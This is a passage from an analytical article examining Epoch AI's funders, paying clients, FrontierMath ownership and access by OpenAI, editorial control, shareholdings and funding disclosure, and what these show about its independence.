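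The latest grant also weakens the claim that Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, didn't know what it was paying for. By October 2026, Epoch had been publicly neutral for more than a year, and the disputes over FrontierMath and Mechanize were well known. Coefficient Giving must have thought the research was worth the money anyway, perhaps because it judged that good data reduces risk even if the people who collect it are neutral. The grant therefore doesn't show that Epoch shares its funder's aims.

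The smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, a funder of work on AI risk, who gave $600,000. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

Epoch's clients include METR and two investment firms, as well as AI developers and the EU AI Office. Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs bought consultations, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought research on trends in reinforcement learning. This is better evidence of investors' interest in AI forecasts than the stories about Wall Street studying METR's graph, because it identifies firms that paid for the work. It doesn't show whether they invested more or less in AI as a result.

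Epoch AI doesn't say how much any client paid, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on AI companies. One LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI had commissioned 300, which lowers the bottom of the range to about $190,000. That amount is small next to the grants but could still matter to the staff whose project it paid for.

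**Access and ownership.** An access agreement shows who could use a benchmark to improve their models, but not whether they did. OpenAI is the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, and it owns the commissioned problems. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, for example by publishing them or offering any company access for a fee.

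That would deal with the complaint that one company had an unfair advantage, and Epoch would no longer need a client's permission to share its own benchmark. But it could make the other complaint worse. If a benchmark helps OpenAI choose better training methods, giving it to every developer would probably speed up AI more. Someone who mainly fears acceleration would prefer that no developer had access.

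**Editorial control.** Sevilla has said that Epoch has complete editorial control over the work Open Philanthropy funds, and that he has rejected topics suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff when they didn't match his plans. For clients' projects, conclusions that the client wouldn't like, such as poor scores for its model, would be some evidence of independence, but only the contracts could show whether the client had a right to delay or block publication. Contract terms can matter even when the client has no say over the scores, as they did for FrontierMath, where OpenAI controlled when Epoch could name it.

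Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, when it expects its work to matter most. Someone who feared rapid progress could buy the same shares for the same reason, so the shares are weak evidence that Epoch wants it. They do create a conflict of interest, because Epoch also publishes forecasts that investors read. Outsiders can't judge how serious the conflict is because Epoch doesn't say how much it holds.

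**Disclosure.** Outsiders can compare Epoch's list of grants with other people's records. The amounts of its first four grants from Open Philanthropy match the funder's figures to the dollar, but the dates don't always match. Epoch dates the grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a record from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's money, gives February 2025. The two dates may simply mark when the grant was agreed and when it was recorded.

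FrontierMath's funding is now easy to find, and even the notes to Our World in Data's chart of the scores mention OpenAI. After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to disclose its funding and data-access agreements with industry. Contributors to its next commissioned benchmark will be best placed to judge whether Epoch keeps its promise. Its public list of funding leaves out donations below $70,000 and can omit small projects for clients.

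The list also leaves out the work that Epoch turned down. In 2022 someone at Epoch recalled at least three occasions when it had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. If Epoch published a yearly count of such cases and its general reasons, readers would have some idea of how much acceleration it considers too much, though they would still have to trust Epoch to count honestly.
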